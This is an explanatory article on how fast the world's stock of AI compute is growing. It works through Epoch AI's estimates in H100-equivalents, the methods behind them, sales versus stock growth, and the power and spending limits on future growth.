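# The growth rate of the world's stock of AI compute

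## What the stock of AI compute is and how its growth is expressed

The stock of AI compute is the combined computing power of all the specialised AI chips in existence at a given date. It limits how much AI work the world can do at once, both training models and running them to produce answers (inference). The most detailed public estimates of its size come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its figures imply that the stock grows by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3 a year, depending on the chips and years counted.

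### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. Most of these steps can run at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units finishes them far faster than an ordinary processor. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from). Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has a series named Trainium. One such chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a large model needs thousands of them working together.

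The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it can do each second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition, on numbers that need not be whole. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, peaks at just under 2 × 10¹⁵ (two thousand trillion) operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers.

Figures like that are hard to picture, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, expresses computing power as a number of H100s. The H100 serves as the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion to H100-equivalents (H100e) is:

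H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)

"Dense" means that the speed is measured on the full calculation. Some chips can skip zeros, which can double the advertised speed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 2.3 times as many as the H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. The total stock is the sum of the H100e for every type of chip.

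The ratios differ a great deal from chip to chip. The table works them out from Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (a slowed-down version for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 | 6.7 million |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 5.0 million |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 3.2 million |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 1.5 million |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 1.3 million |
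| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 1.0 million |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 | 0.43 million |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | 0.40 million |

The number of chips alone is therefore a poor measure of computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer models are faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that quarter's shipments at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, with a total computing power of roughly 20 million H100e. The two figures match only because the average chip shipped by then happened to be about as fast as an H100.

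H100-equivalents (H100e) measure theoretical peak performance. Real workloads reach only part of that peak, and other metrics, such as memory or performance in a different number format, can rank the same chips differently.

### Four quantities easily mistaken for the stock

Additions are the computing power of the chips newly sold or installed in a quarter or a year, and the stock is their running total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100e of chips sold. If so, around 13 million of those were added that year. The stock and additions can grow at different rates, and a headline about "AI compute" may refer to either.

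The compute used in a training run is a total, measured in FLOP, while the stock is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Twenty million H100e at their theoretical peak would do about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations a second, enough to finish that run in three and a half hours. In practice, no developer can use anywhere near the whole stock, and no run works at peak speed.

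A single company's compute can grow at a different rate from the world's stock. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Its compute roughly quadrupled each year, faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. OpenAI mostly rents this compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks who owns the chips, and most leading AI developers do not own the ones they use. Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes renting it to other firms. Adding an owner's chips to those its tenants use therefore counts some of them twice.

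The stock of AI compute is much narrower than the world's total computing power, since it excludes phones, laptops and ordinary servers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) also excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and its gaming GPUs, although some AI practitioners use the latter. Its data cover five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which together account for the large majority of AI computing power. The data omit smaller series, such as the chips Meta designs for itself, so the "world" total is probably a little low.

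### Sold, installed and running

Epoch AI mainly counts chips sold or delivered. It has to estimate these numbers because chip companies do not consistently publish how many they sell. For Nvidia, You and colleagues start from the company's reported AI computing revenue, split it among chip models with the help of its remarks to investors, and divide by estimated prices. They base their estimates for Google on what it pays Broadcom, for Amazon on the size of its known data centers, and for Huawei on other analysts' estimates. In most of the resulting uncertainty ranges, the top is about twice the bottom.

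The Nvidia figures can be checked against sales disclosed by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that through October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and the closely related H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China in both cases. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell shortfall matters more than the Hopper excess because each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s. If all the Blackwells ran at the B200's speed, the model's total would be about 7% below Huang's in H100e, which is fairly close for an estimate based on revenue and guessed prices.

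An AI chip starts working some time after it is sold. Nvidia may book the sale when a server manufacturer takes the chip, before any data center has it. Someone then has to build the chip into a server, ship it, install it and connect it to power and cooling. If the local grid can't supply enough electricity, the chip sits unused. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it said installation took weeks.

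Because of this delay, the stock of compute sold is much larger than the stock in use. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag from sale to use is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. These figures are the cumulative sales totals from three and six months earlier, and Epoch AI says it does not know the exact lag. The difference is large because the stock was growing so fast, and a quantity that triples in a year rises by about a third every three months. The choice of lag also changes other results, such as OpenAI's share of the running stock. Its 1.7 million H100e are about 11% of 16 million and 14% of 12 million.

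The growth rate is much less sensitive to this lag, because a constant lag shifts the whole curve later without changing its steepness. In a separate estimate for Nvidia chips only, Epoch AI assumed a lag of three months and also tested lags of one and six months. The total ranged from 3 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (at 16-bit precision), while growth stayed at 2.3 to 2.4 times a year. The growth rate would change only if the lag itself changed over time. If power shortages made chips wait longer each year, for example, the running stock would grow more slowly than the total sold, and faster installation would have the opposite effect.

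### Growth factor and doubling time

The growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in one year. A stock with a growth factor of 3.3 (written 3.3×) ends the year 3.3 times as large as it began, which is an increase of 230%, not 330%. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if the factor stays the same. After *t* years a stock that starts at *S* has grown to *S* × *g*ᵗ, where *g* is the growth factor. Setting *g*ᵗ equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years, or in months:

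doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

Epoch AI, for example, has published growth factors of 2.3× for the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips since 2019, about 2.5× for the industry's quarterly additions since 2024, and 3.3× for quarterly sales by the main designers since 2022.

| Growth factor | Doubling time | Growth per quarter | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 10 months | 23% | 12 |
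| 2.5× | 9 months | 26% | 16 |
| 3.3× | 7 months | 35% | 36 |

Doubling times make differences in growth rate look smaller than they are. In three years, a stock that doubles every ten months grows to about 12 times its starting size, and one that doubles every seven months grows to about 36 times.

Analysts plot growth of this kind on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 million to 10 million is as tall as the step from 10 million to 100 million. Steady multiplication appears as a straight line because the logarithm of the stock rises by the same amount, ln *g*, every year. To estimate *g*, analysts fit a line to the logarithms of the data and convert its slope back into a yearly factor. On an ordinary scale, the early years would be unreadable. Epoch AI's Nvidia series rises about 3,000-fold, from 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at the start of 2017 to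 3.9 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, so on an ordinary chart 30 centimetres high the first point would sit a tenth of a millimetre above the axis.

The logarithmic scale also shows why one can know the growth rate more accurately than the size of the stock. If every estimate in a series is too high by the same proportion, say 30%, the line moves up but its slope does not change. Errors that vary over time do change the slope, for example when a price estimate is right for 2023 but wrong for 2025.

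### Where the record begins

The deep-learning era, in which networks of many layers became the main method of AI, conventionally starts in 2012. That year AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin after training on two Nvidia graphics cards (GPUs), and many researchers then turned to GPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead measures the growth of training compute from 2010.

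For the stock, the choice between those dates hardly matters, because there is little to measure in either year. AlexNet's two cards were gaming hardware, which today's counts exclude, and sales figures cannot distinguish cards bought for research from cards bought for gaming. Epoch AI's Nvidia table has rows from the last quarter of 2012, but every value is blank or zero until the first quarter of 2017. The first positive entry looks doubtful because it is for Volta, a chip generation that Nvidia announced only in May 2017, and it comes one quarter before any entry for Pascal, the previous generation.

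The *AI Chip Sales* data begin later still, in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for most of the other designers. This has little effect on an estimate of the present stock, because when a stock triples every year, everything sold more than two years ago makes up only about a ninth of the total. But any growth rate given for the period "since 2012" is based on very little data for its first five years.

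## Measured growth since 2012

The evidence for the stock's growth rate comes mainly from two Epoch AI estimates. In the first, from February 2025, the stock of computing power in Nvidia's chips grew 2.3× a year from 2019. In the second, from January 2026 and based on sales by the five largest chip designers, the computing power sold each quarter grew 3.3× a year from 2022. The gap between the two rates is smaller than it looks because the second is for sales rather than the stock. Neither estimate covers 2012 to 2016.

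### Nvidia's chips since 2019

For the 2025 estimate, Epoch AI took Nvidia's data-center revenue from the company's accounts and the mix of chips from Epoch's own dataset of AI clusters (data centers and supercomputers filled with AI chips). The dataset lists each cluster's chip model, number of chips and starting date. It focuses on clusters of at least 1,500 H100e that opened in 2019 or later, but is also meant to include the 20 largest from before 2019.

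For each quarter, the researchers estimate spending on known clusters by multiplying the number of chips in newly opened clusters by their estimated prices. They compare this spending with Nvidia's data-center revenue, about 80% of which they attribute to AI chips and the rest to networking equipment. The known clusters account for only about a fifth of the revenue, so the researchers scale up every chip count until the spending matches the revenue.

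Suppose the dataset shows 20,000 new H100s at $25,000 each and 10,000 new A100s at $10,000 each in one quarter, for a total of $600 million in known spending. If Nvidia took in $3 billion for AI chips that quarter, the true numbers must be about five times as high, or 100,000 H100s and 50,000 A100s. Together these equal roughly 116,000 H100e.

This method can work with an incomplete dataset because Nvidia's revenue determines the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper on the dataset, estimates that the dataset covers 10–20% of the capacity of all AI supercomputers. But the method is accurate only if the unknown clusters contain about the same mix of chips as the known ones. If they contain a larger share of old chips, the method overstates the computing power that Nvidia's revenue bought.

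The researchers also assume that chip prices fall by 30% a year after release, which fits reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price after two years (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). They assume that chips start working three months after Nvidia books the sale and last five years on average. For each date, they subtract the chips that should have failed by then and add up the dense 16-bit speeds of the rest.

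The running total reached an estimated 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2024 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹), or about 4 million H100e. An exponential curve fitted to the total since 2019 rises by 2.3× a year (90% interval 2.2 to 2.5). The total grew about 150-fold between the first quarter of 2019 and the last quarter of 2024, or 2.4× a year, which is consistent with the fit.

Growth is less regular from year to year. The series grows by 2.1× to 2.6× in each year from 2019 to 2022, by only 1.7× in 2023 and by 2.7× in 2024. The slow growth in 2023 is odd because H100 sales took off that year. The lag explains some of the slowdown, since it moves sales from the last quarter of 2023 into 2024. The price assumption probably explains more, as the comparison with the later estimate below shows.

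To get the intervals, the researchers used a bootstrap. They made 500 alternative versions of the dataset by drawing clusters from it at random, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole calculation on each version. The middle 90% of the results is the interval. It reflects the luck of which clusters happened to be public, and leaves out any error in the assumptions. Epoch AI tested those separately, changing one at a time:

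| Change to the method | Growth per year | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3× | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Prices fall 10% to 40% a year | 2.3× to 2.4× | 3 to 5 × 10²¹ |
| Lag of one or six months | 2.3× to 2.4× | 3 to 5 × 10²¹ |
| Largest cluster in each quarter left out | 2.4× | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Average chip life of three years | 2.3× | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Average chip life of nine years | 2.3× | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Yearly instead of quarterly totals | 2.1× | 4 × 10²¹ |

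The growth rate barely changes in these tests, but each test applies a single value to the whole period, so none of them covers an error that drifts over time. The share of revenue that comes from chips may have drifted, since Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in a deal announced in 2019 and has sold more networking equipment since. The researchers think the share stayed between 70% and 90% throughout. Even a fall from 90% in 2019 to 70% in 2024 would lower the growth rate only to about 2.2×, so this particular drift matters little.

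Second-hand chips are a smaller problem. A chip that moves from one cluster to another can appear in the dataset twice. But if chips typically change hands after three years, the resold ones date from when the stock was about a twelfth of its present size (2.3³ is about 12), so double counting can't add much to the total.

### Sales by the main designers since 2022

The January 2026 estimate replaces the cluster dataset with the *AI Chip Sales* data, where the chip counts come mostly from dividing revenue by price.

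For Nvidia, the starting point is "compute" revenue, which the company reports separately from networking. It was $11.3 billion (partly an estimate) in the fiscal year ending January 2023, then $38.9 billion and $102.3 billion in the next two years. Software and cloud services make up 1–5% of this revenue.

The quarter to April 2025 is an example of how to convert revenue into a number of chips. Nvidia's compute revenue was about $35 billion, and the company put Blackwell's share at nearly 70%, or about $25 billion. At $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that is between 590,000 and 750,000 Blackwells. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so they added 1.5 to 1.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

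Price is the least certain input. H100 prices in press and analyst reports range from $20,000 to $40,000, and some may include parts of the server around the chip. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the 4 million Hopper chips sold outside China brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But the revenue Epoch AI assigns to those chips adds up to about $126 billion. Epoch AI settled on average prices that fall from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

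With these prices, the model's estimate is slightly above Huang's count for Hopper chips and about 15% below his count for Blackwells. Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell one, because Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells, counting the two halves of each chip separately, and the model's equivalent is about 5 million. Perhaps the researchers assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. Undercounting Blackwells, the newer generation, would make measured growth slightly too low.

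The estimate for Google's TPUs starts with Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was $12.2 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Custom AI chips brought in 65–70% of that, and subtracting about $1 billion from Meta leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. The price of a TPU is estimated by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same money bought 50% more chips.

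Amazon's chips provided a test of the approach, and the estimate was far too high. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated total Trainium2 shipments at 2.5 million, working largely from satellite images of Amazon's data centers and analysts' reports. A month later Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI now uses that figure. The error had little effect on the world total, because 1.1 million Trainium2s are about 0.74 million H100e, or 4% of the stock at the end of 2025.

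AMD has disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and the model divides that revenue among chip types and quarters. Huawei publishes nothing comparable. Outside estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), and the model follows SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI converted everything to H100e, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the amount sold in each quarter. The slope corresponds to growth of 3.3× a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months (six to eight). The interval reflects how far the quarters scatter around the line, but not the uncertainty in each quarter's own estimate.

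The estimated growth rate also depends on which quarters are included in the fit. The table behind the estimate, in a version from late January 2026, has 14 quarters with complete Nvidia figures, from spring 2022 to September 2025. Fitting a line to those quarters gives growth of about 3.9× a year for all designers, and 3.3× for Nvidia alone. Adding the quarters with incomplete data at either end of the table lowers the figure for all designers to about 3.4×, so incomplete data may have lowered the published rate.

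Another error has the opposite effect and overstates growth. AMD, Amazon and Huawei appear in the table only from 2024, so their arrival looks like a sudden jump in sales. Epoch AI expects this to matter little, saying these companies accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. But its table shows them with about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year, or nearer 20% after the Amazon correction. Part of the difference between 3.3× for Nvidia and 3.9× for all companies therefore comes from when the records begin.

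### Why the two rates differ

Epoch AI presented its January 2026 estimate as growth in total computing capacity, but fitted it to quarterly sales. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), now labels the measure "new compute growth". The stock and sales grow at the same rate only once sales have grown at a steady rate for several years. Sales growth sped up after 2022, and sales grew faster than the stock because the stock still included compute sold in earlier years.

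Joining the two datasets gives a fairer comparison. The 2025 estimate puts Nvidia's stock at the end of 2021 at 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 0.33 million H100e. Adding the Nvidia chips sold since then, as recorded in the sales data, brings the total to about 11 million H100e in September 2025, a growth rate of about 2.5× a year. This is much closer to 2.3× than to 3.3×.

This figure may be too low, because the 2025 estimate probably counts too many older chips. It adds the equivalent of about 1.7 million A100s during 2022, when Nvidia's revenue from AI chips was about $12 billion a year, so each A100 would have cost about $7,000. The sales data assume an A100 cost $10,000 to $15,000 that year, and press reports from 2023 support the lower end. The difference comes from the 2025 estimate's rule that prices fall 30% a year, which looks too steep for Nvidia's chips during a shortage. In the sales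 data, the prices of Hopper chips fall by only 8 or 9% a year. Overcounting chips in 2022 also makes later growth look slow, which helps explain the odd result for 2023. Halving the stock at the end of 2021, which is probably too large a correction, raises growth to about 3.1× a year. A range of 2.5× to 3.1× a year therefore seems reasonable for the growth of Nvidia's stock since 2021.

The starting dates, 2019 and 2022, matter little. The 2025 estimate still gives 2.3× when measured only from the end of 2021 to the end of 2024. The end dates matter somewhat more, because the sales data extend into 2025, when Blackwell chips were arriving in large numbers and, according to Epoch AI, the world stock tripled.

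The choice of number format has a small effect on measured growth. The 2025 estimate uses 16-bit speeds, while the sales data use 8-bit speeds. Like the H100, most newer chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so their speeds relative to the H100 stay the same. Some older chips run no faster with 8-bit numbers. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses its 16-bit speed, which gives it about half the weight it would have in a 16-bit comparison. This makes the older stock look smaller and growth look slightly faster, mainly for non-Nvidia chips.

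Retired chips affect the growth rate even less. The 2025 estimate, unlike the sales data, subtracts them, but the growth rate stayed at 2.3× when the assumed chip lifetime was raised from three years to nine.

### The size of the stock by date

The table gives both datasets in millions of H100e. The Nvidia column shows chips in use, converted at the H100's 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The column for all designers is a running total of sales that starts from zero in 2022, so it is much too low for 2022 and somewhat too low for 2023.

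| Date | Nvidia chips in use | Chips sold since 2022, main designers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 0.03 | |
| End of 2019 | 0.05 | |
| End of 2020 | 0.14 | |
| End of 2021 | 0.33 | |
| End of 2022 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| End of 2023 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| End of 2024 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| September 2025 | | 16.5 |
| End of 2025 | | about 20 |
| September 2026 | | about 43 (extrapolated) |

The two columns can be compared for Nvidia alone at the end of 2024. The sales data give 4.7 million H100e of Nvidia chips sold since 2022, against 3.9 million in use. The three-month lag accounts for the difference. Nvidia sold 1.2 million H100e in the last quarter of 2024, and removing those leaves about 3.5 million, plus whatever survived from before 2022. The two methods therefore give nearly the same estimate of Nvidia's stock in 2024, and differ mostly in their estimates for 2022.

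Some published totals differ only because their data end on different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported more than 15 million H100e when the sales database opened in January 2026, but its Nvidia data ended in October 2025. The later figure of about 20 million includes data through the end of 2025.

The stock of AI compute in September 2026 can be roughly estimated from published growth rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a finding of 18 November that computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year. If that year ended in September, the stock grew from 16.5 million H100e to about 43 million. Quarterly additions give a similar total. Their growth has slowed since 2024 to about 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the four quarters to September 2026 would have added about 29 million H100e, bringing the stock to about 45 million. The agreement is weak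 confirmation because both rates come from the same sales data.

### Missing chips and missing years

The sales data leave out the smaller designers, whose combined share of the world's AI computing power is probably under 10%, according to Epoch AI, which describes its checks on several of these companies as shallow. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 by its specifications, but a large write-off of unsold stock that year suggests that it fell short. The data also omit Microsoft's Maia chips and those of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. A small designer's sales may add little to the total. Cambricon, a Chinese designer added to the database after January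 2026, sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, equal to less than 30,000 H100e.

The lack of data on Google's own chips, called TPUs, before late 2022 is a more serious gap, since Google was already using them on a large scale. The 2025 estimate left TPUs out for lack of data, and Epoch AI warned that their total computing power might rival that of Nvidia's chips. Later sales data make this unlikely for recent years, because the TPUs Google bought in 2023 had only about 18% as much computing power as the chips Nvidia sold that year. There is no count for earlier years. If Google had a large stock early on, the world's total started from a higher base and has grown more slowly than Nvidia's sales suggest.

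The 2025 estimate starts in 2017, but it can reliably measure growth only from 2019. Although its revenue data begin in 2015, its systematic coverage of clusters begins in 2019. The estimated stock rises about ninefold during 2018, which probably reflects the few large machines in the dataset more than growth in the world's stock.

### Dependence on one organisation

Epoch AI produced both growth estimates, the conversion to H100e, and the yearly totals. Press reports repeat these totals and so add no independent evidence. For instance, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports the January 2026 database. The data and much of the code are public, so others can check the arithmetic, but a mistaken assumption about prices or the mix of chips would affect every figure based on it.

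Outside evidence comes mainly from the chip companies. Nvidia's published revenue is the most important because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing power sold and the figure doesn't depend on a model. Its compute revenue grew about ninefold in the two fiscal years to January 2025, or 3× a year. Newer chips also deliver more computing power per dollar, which is consistent with Nvidia's sales growing 3.3× a year when measured in H100e. Huang's chip counts and Amazon's Trainium2 figure are also useful, but each is a single cumulative total, so neither gives a growth rate by itself.

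Epoch AI reports that, according to OpenAI's disclosures, the computers OpenAI uses had about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures confirm very fast growth at one of the largest users, but not the rate for the world, because OpenAI was expanding faster than the industry as a whole.

A physical count of data centers would be a better check on the sales data because it would not depend on chip prices. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks sites through satellite images and permits. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, a percentage that depends on an estimate of the world total.

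## Growth of the stock and growth of yearly additions

A simple identity links the stock of AI compute to the yearly additions. Over any year:

stock at year's end = stock at its start + additions − retirements

When chip sales speed up or slow down, yearly additions change at once, but the stock's growth rate takes a few years to adjust. The growth rate of additions is therefore the better measure of the current trend. Additions have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

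### How the stock's growth follows that of additions

Without retirements, the stock's growth factor in a given year is 1 + additions ÷ starting stock. Suppose that additions grow by a constant factor *g* and that the stock grew by a larger factor, *G*, this year. Next year additions will be *g* times as large, but the starting stock will be *G* times as large. Additions will then be a smaller fraction of the starting stock, and the stock will grow more slowly. With a little algebra:

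next year's gap between the two factors = (*G* − *g*) ÷ *G*

The gap between the stock's growth factor, *G*, and that of yearly additions, *g*, is divided by *G* each year, so the two converge faster when the stock is growing quickly. If *G* is 3 and *g* is 2.5, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.17 after one year and 0.06 after two. The same formula applies when the stock initially grows more slowly than additions, in which case *G* rises towards *g*.

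The stock tripled to about 20 million H100e in 2025, and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024, according to Epoch AI. That implies additions of 13.3 million in 2025 and 4.9 million in 2024. The table extends both series, in millions of H100e, assuming additions grow 2.5× a year from 2026.

| Year | Stock at start | Additions | Stock at end | Growth of additions | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
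| 2024 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 | | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 | 2.7× | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 20 | 33 | 53 | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 53 | 83 | 137 | 2.5× | 2.6× |

The figure of 53 million for the end of 2026 fits the earlier estimate of 43 to 45 million for September, since one more quarter at this pace adds about 10 million.

Retirements barely affect these numbers. If chips last five years, those retiring in 2026 date from 2021, when the stock of Nvidia chips grew by about 0.2 million H100e. That is less than 1% of the additions for 2026.

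The stock's growth, shown in the last column of the table, falls from 3.9× to 2.6× in three years, mostly as a delayed effect of 2023, when additions grew much faster than they do now. Readers could mistake this for a sharp slowdown, but additions grow at a steady 2.5× in the last two of those years. The stock's growth also lags when additions speed up. If the stock and additions had both been growing 2.3× a year and additions then jumped sixfold, the stock would grow only 4.4× that year.

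Additions are an imperfect measure because they fluctuate from quarter to quarter. Working out how much AI work the world can do also requires knowing the stock.

### Additions since 2023

The most recent estimate, from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. That is down from roughly 6× in 2023, when H100 sales took off. At the 2023 rate, additions double in less than five months.

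Epoch AI's sales table from January 2026 also shows the jump. Additions grew by a factor of 5.9, from about 0.09 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.53 million in the last quarter of 2023. Epoch AI's earlier growth rate of 3.3× a year since 2022 averages over this surge and the slower growth that followed. It describes the whole period reasonably well, but 2.5× is a better starting point for a projection.

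### Is growth still slowing?

Juniewicz and You also see some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. With only about ten quarters of data, a modest slowdown is hard to detect. A fall from 2.7× to 2.3× a year, for example, would lower quarterly growth from 28% to 23%. The quarterly totals in the January 2026 table vary far more than that:

| Quarter | Additions (million H100e) | Growth over previous quarter |
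|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.92 | |
| Q2 2024 | 1.12 | 21% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 | 22% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 | 40% |
| Q1 2025 | 2.72 | 43% |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 | 28% |

Part of this variation comes from the arrival of new chips. Growth was slowest in 2024 just before Nvidia's Blackwell generation went on sale, and it roughly doubled in the two quarters when Blackwell arrived. Nvidia's sales follow the same pattern, growing 19% and 22% before Blackwell and then 49% and 37%. Computing power per dollar also improves in bursts. Epoch AI found that it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell took over.

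The latest data may come from another such lull. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that it had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. If the wait for Rubin explains the slowdown, quarterly growth should rise well above 26% (equivalent to 2.5× a year) once the data include those sales. If growth stays below 26%, the slowdown is probably more than a temporary lull.

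Errors in the data can also look like a change in growth. Epoch AI spreads the sales in each company's fiscal quarter evenly over calendar quarters, which blurs any turning point. It also revises its estimates, sometimes by a lot. According to its *Changelog*, a January 2026 revision raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, mainly because Google had switched to newer models faster than Epoch AI had assumed.

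TPUs provide the most striking evidence against a slowdown. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of TPUs shipped doubled in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of about 1 million H100e. That is large even relative to the world total. If the world's quarterly additions had grown 2.5× from 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, they would have reached about 9.7 million a year later, about 2 million more than in the previous quarter. The increase in TPU shipments would account for about half of that rise.

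But the doubling is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it helped produce the 2.5× growth rate, so it can't count as separate evidence. It also followed a slow period. In the January 2026 table, TPU shipments were already about 0.7 to 0.8 million H100e a quarter in mid-2025, so 2 million a year later is growth of 2.5× to 2.9×, close to the trend for all chips. The timing of new TPU models may also matter, since CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of one, the TPU 8i, that quarter.

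Li (2026) reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock recently grew 2.6× in a year, which suggests that the growth of yearly additions has slowed slightly. If that year ended in September 2026, additions were about 26 million H100e, or 1.6 times the starting stock. This was about 2.3× the 11.6 million added in the previous four quarters. The difference between 2.3× and 2.5× is too small to rely on, given revisions to the data and uncertainty about which months Li's figure covers. It also has little effect on the stock so far. If additions grew 2.3× in 2026, the stock would end the year at 51 million H100e instead of 53 million.

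### Signs of what comes next

Orders and construction do not suggest that growth will slow soon. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, and the company expects $21.7 billion in the fourth, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That would be a 30% increase, although the revenue includes networking chips and chips for customers other than Google.

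Additions can't keep growing 2.5× a year unless data centers have room and power for them. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast about 50 gigawatts of new data-center capacity in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25. The researchers reply that just 40 of the several hundred sites in an advanced stage of construction will deliver more than 24 gigawatts that year.

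The growth rate depends heavily on which of these forecasts is right. A gigawatt can run about 1 million H100e of Nvidia's B200 chips, counting cooling and other overheads. Fitting 83 million H100e (the additions for 2027 in the worked example) into 50 gigawatts would require chips about 1.7 times as efficient as the B200. That is plausible, because Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year, and at that rate a 1.7-fold improvement takes about a year and a half. Fitting them into 25 gigawatts would require a 3.3-fold improvement, which would take about three and a half years. So if Gerstner is right, additions will probably grow much less than 2.5× in 2027.

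Money could also become a limit. In May 2026, Epoch AI observed that the big cloud companies leading the build-out were already putting most of their operating profits into capital spending. But that spending was growing about 70% a year, and the companies expected similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI concluded that capacity would grow 2× to 3× a year, after accounting for better chips.

The time it takes to build new capacity also limits growth, though this limit takes effect more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* models what happens if each tenfold increase in an AI lab's compute stock adds a year to the wait for new capacity. A stock growing 2.5× a year takes two and a half years to grow tenfold. An extra year would make that three and a half years, or growth of 1.9× a year. The effect is probably smaller on the world's stock than on a single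 lab's, because many companies can build medium-sized data centers at the same time.

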